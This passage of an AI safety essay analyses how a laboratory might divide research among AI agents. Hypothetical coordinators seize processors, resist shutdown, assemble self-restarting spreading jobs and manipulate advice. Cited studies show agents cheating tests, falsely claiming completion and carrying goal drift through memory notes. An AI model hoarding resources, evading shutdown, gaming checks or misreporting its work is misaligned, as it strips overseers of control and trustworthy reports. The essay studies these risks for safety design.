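Drexler sketches a similar division for engineering design. One part of the system discusses with people what they want, and another turns their wishes into technical specifications. The core then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. No part has the job of improving itself or steering the wider world towards some outcome.

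In the laboratory's version, the specification states the six-month target, but mainly the coordinator has to use it, when choosing experiments and, to a lesser extent, when allocating processors.

In *The Agentic Researcher*, a supervising person holds the aim of the research, while PaperClaw keeps it in a fixed statement of the main result. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. People have defined a measure of progress, and agents run experiments to improve results on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will later propose the measures and research directions as well, while people evaluate the results much as a funding body does.

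### Three kinds of coordinator

Suppose the coordinator could use assignment 40 to acquire another team's processors for the rest of the programme. Doing so would lower that assignment's score from 0.7 to 0.5, because the coordinator would have less time to choose a good experiment. The extra processors would raise the score of each of the remaining 160 assignments by 0.05.

A human coordinator who wants the programme to succeed has a reason to take the processors, and human managers do sometimes hoard equipment. But the laboratory has long experience of managing people, who usually have other things to lose. A human coordinator could also handle the workload here, since 200 experiments in six months means choosing about three every two working days. If faster agents let the laboratory run 5,000 experiments in that time, the coordinator would have to choose nearly 40 a day and might accept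 whatever an AI adviser recommended.

If the coordinator is an AI system and training reinforces each assignment using only that assignment's score, the coordinator compares 0.7 with 0.5 and has no reason to take the processors. Barak and Edelman make the same point about an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. The programmer could write a faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then earn high scores by passing that test. But training that maximises the score on each task separately doesn't favour this strategy.

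They offer GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next piece of a text, as an existing example. If it had learned to make its whole output as predictable as possible, it might have written "blah" over and over, because after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is easy to predict. It doesn't do this, because its training never rewarded a bad prediction now for making later ones easier.

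As with MONA, the laboratory loses this protection if its training algorithm adds up scores across assignments, or if the overseer rewards the processor grab for its later benefits. The coordinator may still pick up a long-term goal from its instructions or from the overseer's judgements.

If an AI coordinator is instead scored on the programme's result, and that result is the sum of the assignment scores, taking the processors loses it 0.2 points once and gains it 8 points later. Even if later assignments count for less, taking them is worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.8 per assignment. The coordinator would also lose most of its reward if it were shut down in the third week, so training would tend to reinforce whatever prevented a shutdown.

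| Coordinator | Where the six-month aim sits | Does training reward taking processors for later use? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | With the person | Not applicable, but the person may have reasons of their own |
| An AI system scored on each assignment | In its instructions and the overseer's judgement | Only if the overseer scores the step highly |
| An AI system scored on the programme's result | In its reward, and perhaps in its own goals | Yes, if the later gains are large enough |

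Scoring the programme's result is the only option that clearly restores the long-term incentive, but it is a slow way to train. Barak and Edelman point out that if every step can lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each experiment had a 2% chance of ruining the programme, fewer than 2% of programmes would get through all 200 experiments. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Developers now use it to train language-model agents, but the arithmetic is the same. The laboratory could get more frequent rewards by training on simulated or much smaller programmes, though this would also give the coordinator practice at planning across many experiments.

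A person could keep the final decision and use an AI system only as an adviser. How the adviser is scored would still matter, because Drexler warns that advice optimised for results is also optimised to make people follow it. Suppose the adviser recommends an experiment that would cut costs by 2%, and the person has a 50% chance of agreeing to it, so the expected saving is 1%. If the adviser played down the risks, it could raise the chance of agreement to 90% and the expected saving to 1.8%.

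Drexler proposes optimising the advice for how well it works if the coordinator follows it. The expected saving is then 2% however likely the coordinator is to agree, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the risks or otherwise manipulating the decision. The method doesn't remove the reason to tamper with the experiment afterwards if the adviser has access to it. Drexler also worries that competition for users may favour AI systems that give the most appealing advice, even if it is harmful.

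### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

A laboratory that approves every assignment has not necessarily approved their combined effect. Imagine that the coordinator gives out these four assignments over two months:

1. Write a program that finds idle processors.
2. Make processor reservations renew automatically, so that long training jobs don't stop halfway.
3. Copy unfinished models to a second cluster in case the first one fails.
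4. Restart interrupted jobs without waiting for a person.

Each of these is sensible engineering that a reviewer would probably approve, but together they produce a programme that spreads to any free processor, keeps the processors it has and restarts after someone shuts it down.

None of the agents doing this work needs a goal beyond its own assignment. The coordinator might have planned the whole sequence to serve a long-term goal, or it might have had no such goal and responded to four separate inconveniences, which would be closer to Drexler's tropisms. A reviewer who sees one assignment at a time can't tell which happened and may not notice the danger at all. To catch it, the laboratory would have to review what the whole system can do after each change and regularly test its own ability to shut everything down.

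Drexler would add AI critics. He argues that AI systems will find it hard to conspire if there are many of them with different knowledge and roles, and if any one of them can expose the plot. It also helps if each system makes a single decision without remembering earlier ones. In the example, a critic could point out that automatic restarts are dangerous when combined with the other changes. But a critic with no memory of the earlier assignments would need someone to show it all four.

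The critics might also be more alike than Drexler hoped. He expected specialised systems, but a single language model can now do many jobs, so a laboratory may use the same model as coordinator, experimenter and critic. If that model tends to miss a certain danger, adding more copies of it as critics will help very little.

### When sound results lead to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a similar problem with combining research findings. In their scenario, agents and people do alignment research and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation of agents is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong even if no single paper contains a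 mistake.

Their example has ten papers, each offering evidence that the new agent isn't scheming. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.002%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is still a 10% chance after reading them that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times the estimate for independent papers.

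Research agents can make such links more common because they often share model weights and training data. Human reviewers also share biases, and different studies may rely on the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two appear linked, so checking them in pairs would not be enough.

The individual papers may also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat on tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

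Several proposals for supervising advanced AI split a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue and a person may only have to judge one crucial step. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this can help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. However, some parts will still be matters of opinion, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Debate also breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, which is easy to put back together, whereas a safety assessment is made of probabilities, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they depend on each other.

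They list steering a body of research among the tasks that people find hard to supervise. This is the coordinator's job, so the laboratory's short-term scores would be least reliable for the role where it needs them most.

The laboratory could make a similar mistake in its search for cheaper training. Suppose ten experiments each find a change that cuts costs by 1%. Using all ten should save about 9.6% if the changes work independently, but only about 1% if they all remove the same wasted computation. The laboratory can measure the combined saving by training one model with all ten changes. A safety assessment has no equivalent test, because it would be reckless to release a dangerous agent to see what it did. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for safety research than for a programme with a measurable target. The argument concerns honest mistakes, not attempts to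 gain power, but it still matters if the laboratory relies on a safety assessment to decide whether an AI coordinator can run for six months.

One suggestion is to turn the combining of results into a task that the laboratory can score. From time to time, an agent would produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of those predictions would determine the first agent's score. People would then have much less to read. But if the original papers all relied on the same false assumption, a faithful summary could easily repeat it.

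### Competition from undivided agents

The strongest practical incentive not to split up research may be that a single agent does it better. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo describes a dilemma for Drexler's approach, in which powerful services are harder to make safe individually and weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His example of work that is hard to divide is the essay itself. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Research is hard to divide for the same reason when nobody can specify the next step in advance. By the third month, a researcher may suspect that the successful changes all work for the same reason, which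 would affect how they interpret experiment 12 and what they try next. An agent that had seen only its own experiment would be unlikely to think of this.

Shared notes could pass on some of this understanding, but reading them takes time. If each new agent spent one hour of an eight-hour experiment catching up, the laboratory would lose 200 hours, or an eighth of its working time. It might accept that loss in exchange for shorter goals. Missed ideas could be a much larger loss, and they would be hard to measure.

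Ngo also expected separate services to merge, because many tasks require the same abilities. General-purpose language models partly support this prediction. But a laboratory can use a general model for hundreds of short, separate assignments, so merging abilities doesn't have to mean merging goals. Ngo's point about the coordinating service is harder to answer. He thinks it would need a broad understanding of the world and probably "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. If so, they would mainly disagree about whether such a coordinator could match an undivided one.

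Organisations could also remove people from the coordinator's role for the sake of efficiency. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

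However, Drexler argues in his report that companies have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because speed matters less for these than for tactical ones and mistakes are more serious. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person several excellent options, and the person can choose quickly if necessary. This is plausible for a coordinator who chooses one or two experiments a day, but less convincing for a programme with dozens of choices a day, where waiting for a person would leave expensive processors idle.

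Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems with long-term goals would have a large advantage. They argue that sophisticated prediction methods improve less on simple ones the further ahead they look, as in weather forecasting. They also cite Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of large companies scored 6.7 on average, compared with 7.4 for doctors, although the executives earned about three times as much. They infer that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs that require long-term decisions.

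We can infer little about research coordinators from that comparison. Pay depends on many things besides a job's difficulty, and the laboratory's coordinator gets a measured result every day or so, which makes its work more like engineering than running a large company. If AI systems are better at engineering than at long-term strategy, as Barak and Edelman expect, they may be good at coordinating research too.

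Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and a company run entirely by AI. A laboratory could run a small, similar contest by giving the same target and computing budget to a person who coordinates agents on short assignments and to a single agent that runs throughout. If the person's programme achieved nearly as much, the laboratory would have little reason to train an AI coordinator on the final result. If the single agent did far better, the laboratory would have to decide how much slower progress it would accept to keep the long-term aim with a person.

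## Memory that carries over from one project to the next

The agents in a divided programme need a way to pass on what they learn, whoever coordinates them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant with no memory, which spends every Monday rereading the same files and then retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. Persistent memory is information that an agent writes in one episode and that it or another agent reads in a later one. It prevents this waste, and it also lets an agent in an eight-hour episode influence what happens for months afterwards.

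### What passes between episodes

| Form of memory | What a later run receives | How the laboratory can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and summaries | A selection of earlier events, in a model's own words | Delete the file |
| Searchable store | The entries that match the current task | Delete the entry and any others based on it |
| Shared files or message boards | Other agents' findings and requests | Delete every copy that agents have made |
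| Saved code and tools | Procedures, often without the reasons for them | Restore an earlier version |
| Further training on past runs | Changed habits, with no text to inspect | Go back to an earlier version of the model |

Summaries are often automatic. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so the software running the agent regularly replaces older parts of the record with a summary.

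Research systems combine several of these forms. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a system that keeps papers, experiments and reviews in a structured store across whole projects, and uses recurring feedback to update its own skills, protocols and prompts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes AgentRxiv, a preprint server where research agents upload findings and code for later runs to build on. Agents may also find unintended channels, such as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. In *Organon* (2026), a single agent runs for the whole investigation and can revise its own tools, memory and instructions, while the research problem stays fixed.

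### Three conditions

Memory does not by itself extend the reward horizon or the goal horizon. Whether it joins short episodes into one long process depends on three conditions:

1. A later episode's score depends on what an earlier one stored.
2. The agent can foresee this.
3. Training or selection credits the earlier episode for the later score.

Suppose the agent running experiment 40 could write a note telling later runs to reserve 16 processors as soon as they start, whether or not they need them. Writing the note takes a few minutes and lowers the score for experiment 40 from 0.70 to 0.69. If later runs followed it, each of the remaining 160 experiments would score 0.01 higher, but other teams would have fewer processors to use.

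If the laboratory erases the store after every experiment and scores each experiment separately, none of the conditions holds. The note is not available in later experiments, and training slightly discourages writing it.

If only the first condition holds, the habit can still spread by accident. The agent might record, as a matter of routine, that it booked 16 processors at nine o'clock and finished early. The next agent takes this for the normal procedure and does the same, and so do its successors.

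If the agent can also foresee the benefit, whether it writes the note depends on its goal. An agent whose only goal is a high score for experiment 40 has no reason to write it, but one that has adopted the six-month target from its prompt does. Training discourages writing the note, but only by the 0.01 that doing so lowers the score.

Agents can learn to leave helpful notes without foresight if training credits them with later scores. Some will happen to leave notes that help, and training will reinforce whatever produced those notes. When all three conditions hold, the agent can work out which notes will help, and training credits it with 1.6 points for a loss of 0.01. The reward horizon then covers the rest of the programme, even though no run lasts longer than eight hours.

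### Selection among short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test for very simple learners that shows how this can happen without foresight. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own future inputs. The learner faces a version of the earlier choice between taking a point and giving more to the next day's agent. It can defect, or it can cooperate, which lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. The only memory is the environment's record of the last choice.

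The basic learners took the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which compared many learners and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner still trained only on immediate rewards, but in large populations with frequent selection, many learned to cooperate. Each learner was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it couldn't have planned this.

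Krueger and colleagues found two ways this could happen. The outer loop may add up rewards over several rounds, so that the total includes the benefit of earlier cooperation. It may also pick up the correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated in the last round, which misled the Q-learning agents mentioned earlier. Separate experiments supported both explanations. The Q-learning agents, which had no outer loop, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave them a favourable starting point, and always learned to defect without it.

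The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each one's cooperation. This brought cooperation down close to the level without selection, although it still reached about 20% in a small population with selection after every round. Swapping failed in a simulated news service, where selection made the recommender more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge and need different behaviour.

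The laboratory could try something similar by giving each agent's notes to a competing agent, which would weaken selection for agents that leave selfish notes. But research projects diverge too, and the more specific a note is to its own project, the more value it loses when swapped. Notes about warmup schedules, for example, are of little use to a team that filters training data.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the concern to systems that developers repeatedly deploy and retrain. In a simple setting, training myopically on a long-term measure should eventually produce the same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the paper suggests treating the longest horizon in a system's training measures as its effective horizon. A laboratory that retrained its agents every month on a measure of long-term usefulness could therefore lengthen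 their effective horizon.

### Training language models to leave useful notes

Nobody seems to have repeated Krueger and colleagues' test directly with language models, but some developers now build the third condition into training on purpose because it produces better notes.

LaMer, which credits actions with the results of later attempts, also trains the agent to write notes between attempts, using the reward from the next attempt. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, agents that carried over only these notes solved 56.4% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for agents that carried over only the raw record. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), some sessions only store information, and their reward includes the average result of later sessions that use it to answer questions. If the agent answers three of four later questions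 correctly, the earlier session gets 0.75 for its notes, plus a bonus for using its tools properly.

*Meta-TTL* (2026) is closer to Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Between episodes, the system rewrites the agent's instructions, and an outer loop keeps a new way of rewriting them only if it improves results on separate tasks. Later episodes count for more, with the third given three times the weight of the first. In these three methods, credit passes between attempts or sessions on the same task, a much shorter span than a research programme. The same arithmetic would work over 200 experiments, but the rewards would arrive slowly and be very noisy.

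In *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), a different kind of selection may have led models to sacrifice immediate success. As the models improved over repeated rounds of training, their code worked on the first attempt less often, and eventually never. The researchers think the models had learned to write code that would fail informatively, which gave them more attempts to experiment. But the code might also have failed at first because it was more ambitious.

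Developers can train an agent to use memories without rewarding the model that writes them. In *CoReMem* (2026), a frozen copy of the model writes the memories. Training compares sessions with and without them and credits the steps in which the agent acted on a memory. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) instead uses a reward model to judge the quality of each memory action directly. This would resemble MONA's approval reward if the reward model had no access to what happened later.

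### Stored facts and stored goals

A later agent can use a remembered fact, such as "sixteen processors finished the job in an hour", for whatever it is already trying to do, but if it adopts a remembered goal, such as "keep 16 processors reserved", it has a new aim.

Developers have good reasons to store goals. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, explains that explicit high-level goals help agents that would otherwise choose sensible individual actions but lose sight of the overall objective. Shared goals also help agents coordinate. But if the laboratory puts its six-month target in a file that every agent reads, each eight-hour run may start with a six-month goal horizon.

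Agents can also turn a passing request into a standing goal. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users ask for speed during one small coding task, with wording such as "you should prioritize speed here". The agents then wrote notes for later sessions. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to the original task.

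A record of past behaviour can pass on a goal without stating one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a stock-trading simulation where agents had to maximise profit despite pressure to favour low-emission companies. Most of the recent models kept to the goal for 30 steps when they started afresh. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal, they tended to continue its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

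Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps but left its earlier actions in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which this work builds on, attributes this drift mainly to agents copying patterns in their past behaviour, and less to the length of the context. If the laboratory decides in the third month that it wants faster answers instead of cheaper training, changing the agent's target may not be enough while old transcripts remain in use.

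Summaries can make this problem worse. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that recent events that should change what an agent does, such as revised goals and tool failures, had a weaker or distorted effect after they were summarized.

### Effects on compliance and errors

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the notes agents keep from harmless work can make them act unsafely later. Agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file, and users told them to stop asking for confirmation. In later sessions, the agents faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which they should have asked the user or run a check. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%. Raw transcripts used in place of notes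 usually had a smaller effect, so part of the problem came from how the agents rewrote their experience.

Another of their experiments is closer to research. Agents repaired ten outdated software tests, which did need changing, and kept notes on the procedure. The researchers then gave them correct tests that had detected a broken safeguard. In 82% of episodes with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory. On a benchmark whose tests an agent can pass only by violating the specification, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. A research agent with similar notes might apply its repair procedure to the check that would have exposed a false result in experiment 41.

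Most of these models come from one developer, and Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out harmful effects. Other studies have found related problems in different models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models stored experience from harmless tasks and then tested them with harmful requests. All seven became less safe on every test. On the web tasks test, for example, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

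To check whether longer prompts were responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate stayed at 38%. They conclude that agents learn from successful past tasks how to proceed but not when to refrain. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

Irrelevant preferences stored in memory can also affect ordinary technical choices. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 105 scenarios with memories of traits such as impatience or an interest in saving money. The models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. In a laboratory, a note that a researcher was in a hurry could lead a later agent to run too few repetitions of an experiment.

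Memory can also do harm by leaving something out. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After software summarised the history, the models broke it in 30% of cases. All of these violations came when the summary had dropped the rule, and the models broke it in 38% of those cases.

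The loss mainly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a limit on shared processors would be. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six for general safety norms. Chen restored full compliance by inserting the rules again after every summary, which added little text. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports a violation rate of zero when a summary kept the constraints and 87% when it omitted them. An agent can fail in these ways without having a goal beyond its current task.

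### Would an agent protect its memory?

An agent that wants only a good result for experiment 40 loses nothing if the laboratory deletes its notes afterwards. Suppose instead that the agent has the six-month target, and that the notes would save half an hour on each of the remaining 160 runs, or 80 hours in total. A 10% chance of deletion is then an expected loss of eight hours for the programme. Preventing a shutdown may be difficult, but copying a file takes seconds, so even a small expected loss could make copying the notes worthwhile.

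Deleting a stored goal may change what later runs work towards. An agent that already has the goal could regard this as a much bigger loss than deleting facts, which makes later runs slower. But an agent that starts after the deletion never reads the goal and has no reason to restore it. The laboratory should therefore delete stored goals between runs, when no agent has them in its context.

There seems to be no direct test of whether agents resist the deletion of their memory. The closest evidence is in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), which describes a model trained to save its progress before software replaces its context. After training, it saved 5.2 times per episode, up from 1.7, and read almost all of the notes back after the replacement. It also kept most of its success when the software no longer waited for it to save. Training can therefore teach an agent to prepare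 for a reset, but this agent was doing what its developers wanted. The study does not show what it would do if they wanted the notes deleted.

Information can survive a deletion request even when the agent does not resist. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested memory systems by asking them in ordinary language to forget something. One system, A-MEM, could overwrite notes but not delete them. It handled almost all requests to replace information, but most of what users asked it to delete survived. A laboratory that needs to remove a note should delete it directly from the memory store and check for copies.

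### Resets, read-only stores and review

A full reset removes the first condition, because nothing the agent stores can affect a later score, but it also leads to repeated work. If each agent without memory had a 10% chance of repeating a failed experiment, the laboratory would waste about 20 of its 200 experiments, or 160 working hours.

Even then, research can build on earlier results only if something carries over. Experiment 41 may start from code that experiment 40 improved, and the coordinator chooses experiment 41 based on earlier findings. The laboratory can limit what carries over by having agents fill in a form with only the settings, measured loss and processor hours. The form could record that a run used 16 processors but would have no space for advice to reserve them. It would also exclude useful information, such as a suspicion that an improvement was a fluke.

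With a read-only store, agents can consult earlier work but can't add to it, and a person or a separate program enters the results. This stops an agent from leaving instructions for its successors, but the contents can still cause harm. Zhao and colleagues froze a store before their test, and it still raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour from 37% to 50%.

Agents can keep writing notes if humans review them. At ten minutes per experiment, reviewing 200 sets of notes would take about 33 hours, far less than the 267 hours needed to score every step in the earlier example. A reviewer would probably notice an instruction to reserve processors for no reason. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that stored facts can become outdated and that a cautious finding can lose its caveats when a system condenses its memory. These problems are less obvious, and to catch them the reviewer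 needs to see where each claim came from.

Reading the notes is not enough to identify the risky ones, however. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how far notes had broadened the user's original instruction. It rated 93% as too broad, but the ratings did not consistently predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions. For example, a note about updating failed tests can accurately describe what worked and still cause problems later.

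The laboratory could instead test notes by their effects, adapting the comparison in *CoReMem*. It would run experiment 41 with the note, without it, and with a note from an unrelated project, then compare how many processors the agents reserved and whether they followed the rules. This takes about three times the computing power of a single run, so the laboratory might test only notes that many later agents will read.

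Deletion and auditing can also conflict. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (2025) argues that users should be able to delete an agent's memories, while *Springdrift* (2026) proposes a memory that only allows additions, so that people can reconstruct past decisions. The laboratory can do both by keeping the complete record where agents can't read it and deleting entries only from their working store. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends memory that is minimal, reviewable and revocable by default.

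Further training is the hardest form of memory to revoke. If the laboratory trains a new model on runs that followed the processor note, the model may keep reserving processors after the note is gone. The laboratory therefore has to review past runs before training on them. After training, it may only be able to remove the habit by going back to an older model and losing everything else the new one learned.

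## How long a research task AI agents can complete

An agent can carry out a six-month plan, whether the laboratory's or its own, only if it can complete long pieces of work. METR's 50% time horizon measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, not how far into the future the model's goals extend. But the length of the tasks agents can complete largely determines when a laboratory could hand a whole research programme over to them, and how much it would save by doing so.

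### From timed people to a curve

METR tests AI agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to complete the same tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When it has no reliable times from these attempts, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

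Each model then makes six attempts at every task. After checking the attempts for reward hacking, METR fits a logistic curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task length. One way to write it is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of completing a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by the same factor.

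Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its odds of success therefore fall from four to one on 27-minute tasks to even on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, a drop by a factor of roughly 1.5 each time task length doubles. On the same curve, the model would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, treats the whole curve as a more complete summary than the 50% figure alone.

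*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a human. The agent's 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, this would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5, at least, doesn't fit the pattern well.

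An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes retries less useful. If every attempt had an even chance of success, three attempts at each task would complete 87.5% of them. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, three attempts would complete only 62.5%. If an agent fails at an experiment, a laboratory may need a person to complete it instead of running the agent again.

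### The measured series

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models had become more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning and using tools. If the results carried over to real software work, the trend implied that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

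In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take at least eight hours, up from 14. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35%, which made recent progress look faster.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
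| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | About 16 hours | Beyond this point, METR considers its measurements unreliable |

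The first five rows are METR's January estimates. These values are no longer exact because on 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely.

The interval for Opus 4.6, which the journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubled every four months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The noise comes from a shortage of tasks that the best models fail, because METR needs both successes and failures to locate the 50% point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set of tasks "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

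In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus pointed out that METR had run out of difficult tasks only for measuring 50% success. At 80% or 95% success, the same tasks would still leave agents plenty of room to improve. He also argued that a 50% success rate is a low standard for reliable work.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement.

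The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* while treating the human task times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

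### From 16 hours to six months

How soon AI agents could progress from 16-hour tasks to a research programme depends on which growth rate continues. Time Horizon 1.1 estimates that the length of task agents can complete has doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days since 2019, with the last figure using older estimates for the earliest models. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks of t hours would take log₂(t/16) doublings.

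| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 22 months |
| Six working months (1,000 hours) | 6.0 | 17 months | 24 months | 39 months |
| The laboratory's 200 experiments, if each depends on the last (1,600 hours) | 6.6 | 19 months | 27 months | 43 months |

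Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview, models would reach six working months some time between autumn 2027 and summer 2029.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend more formally to tasks of up to a working year, or 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and recalculates the trend 10,000 times with different selections of models to get a range of dates. The range accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of tasks, which METR has found can also change the trend.

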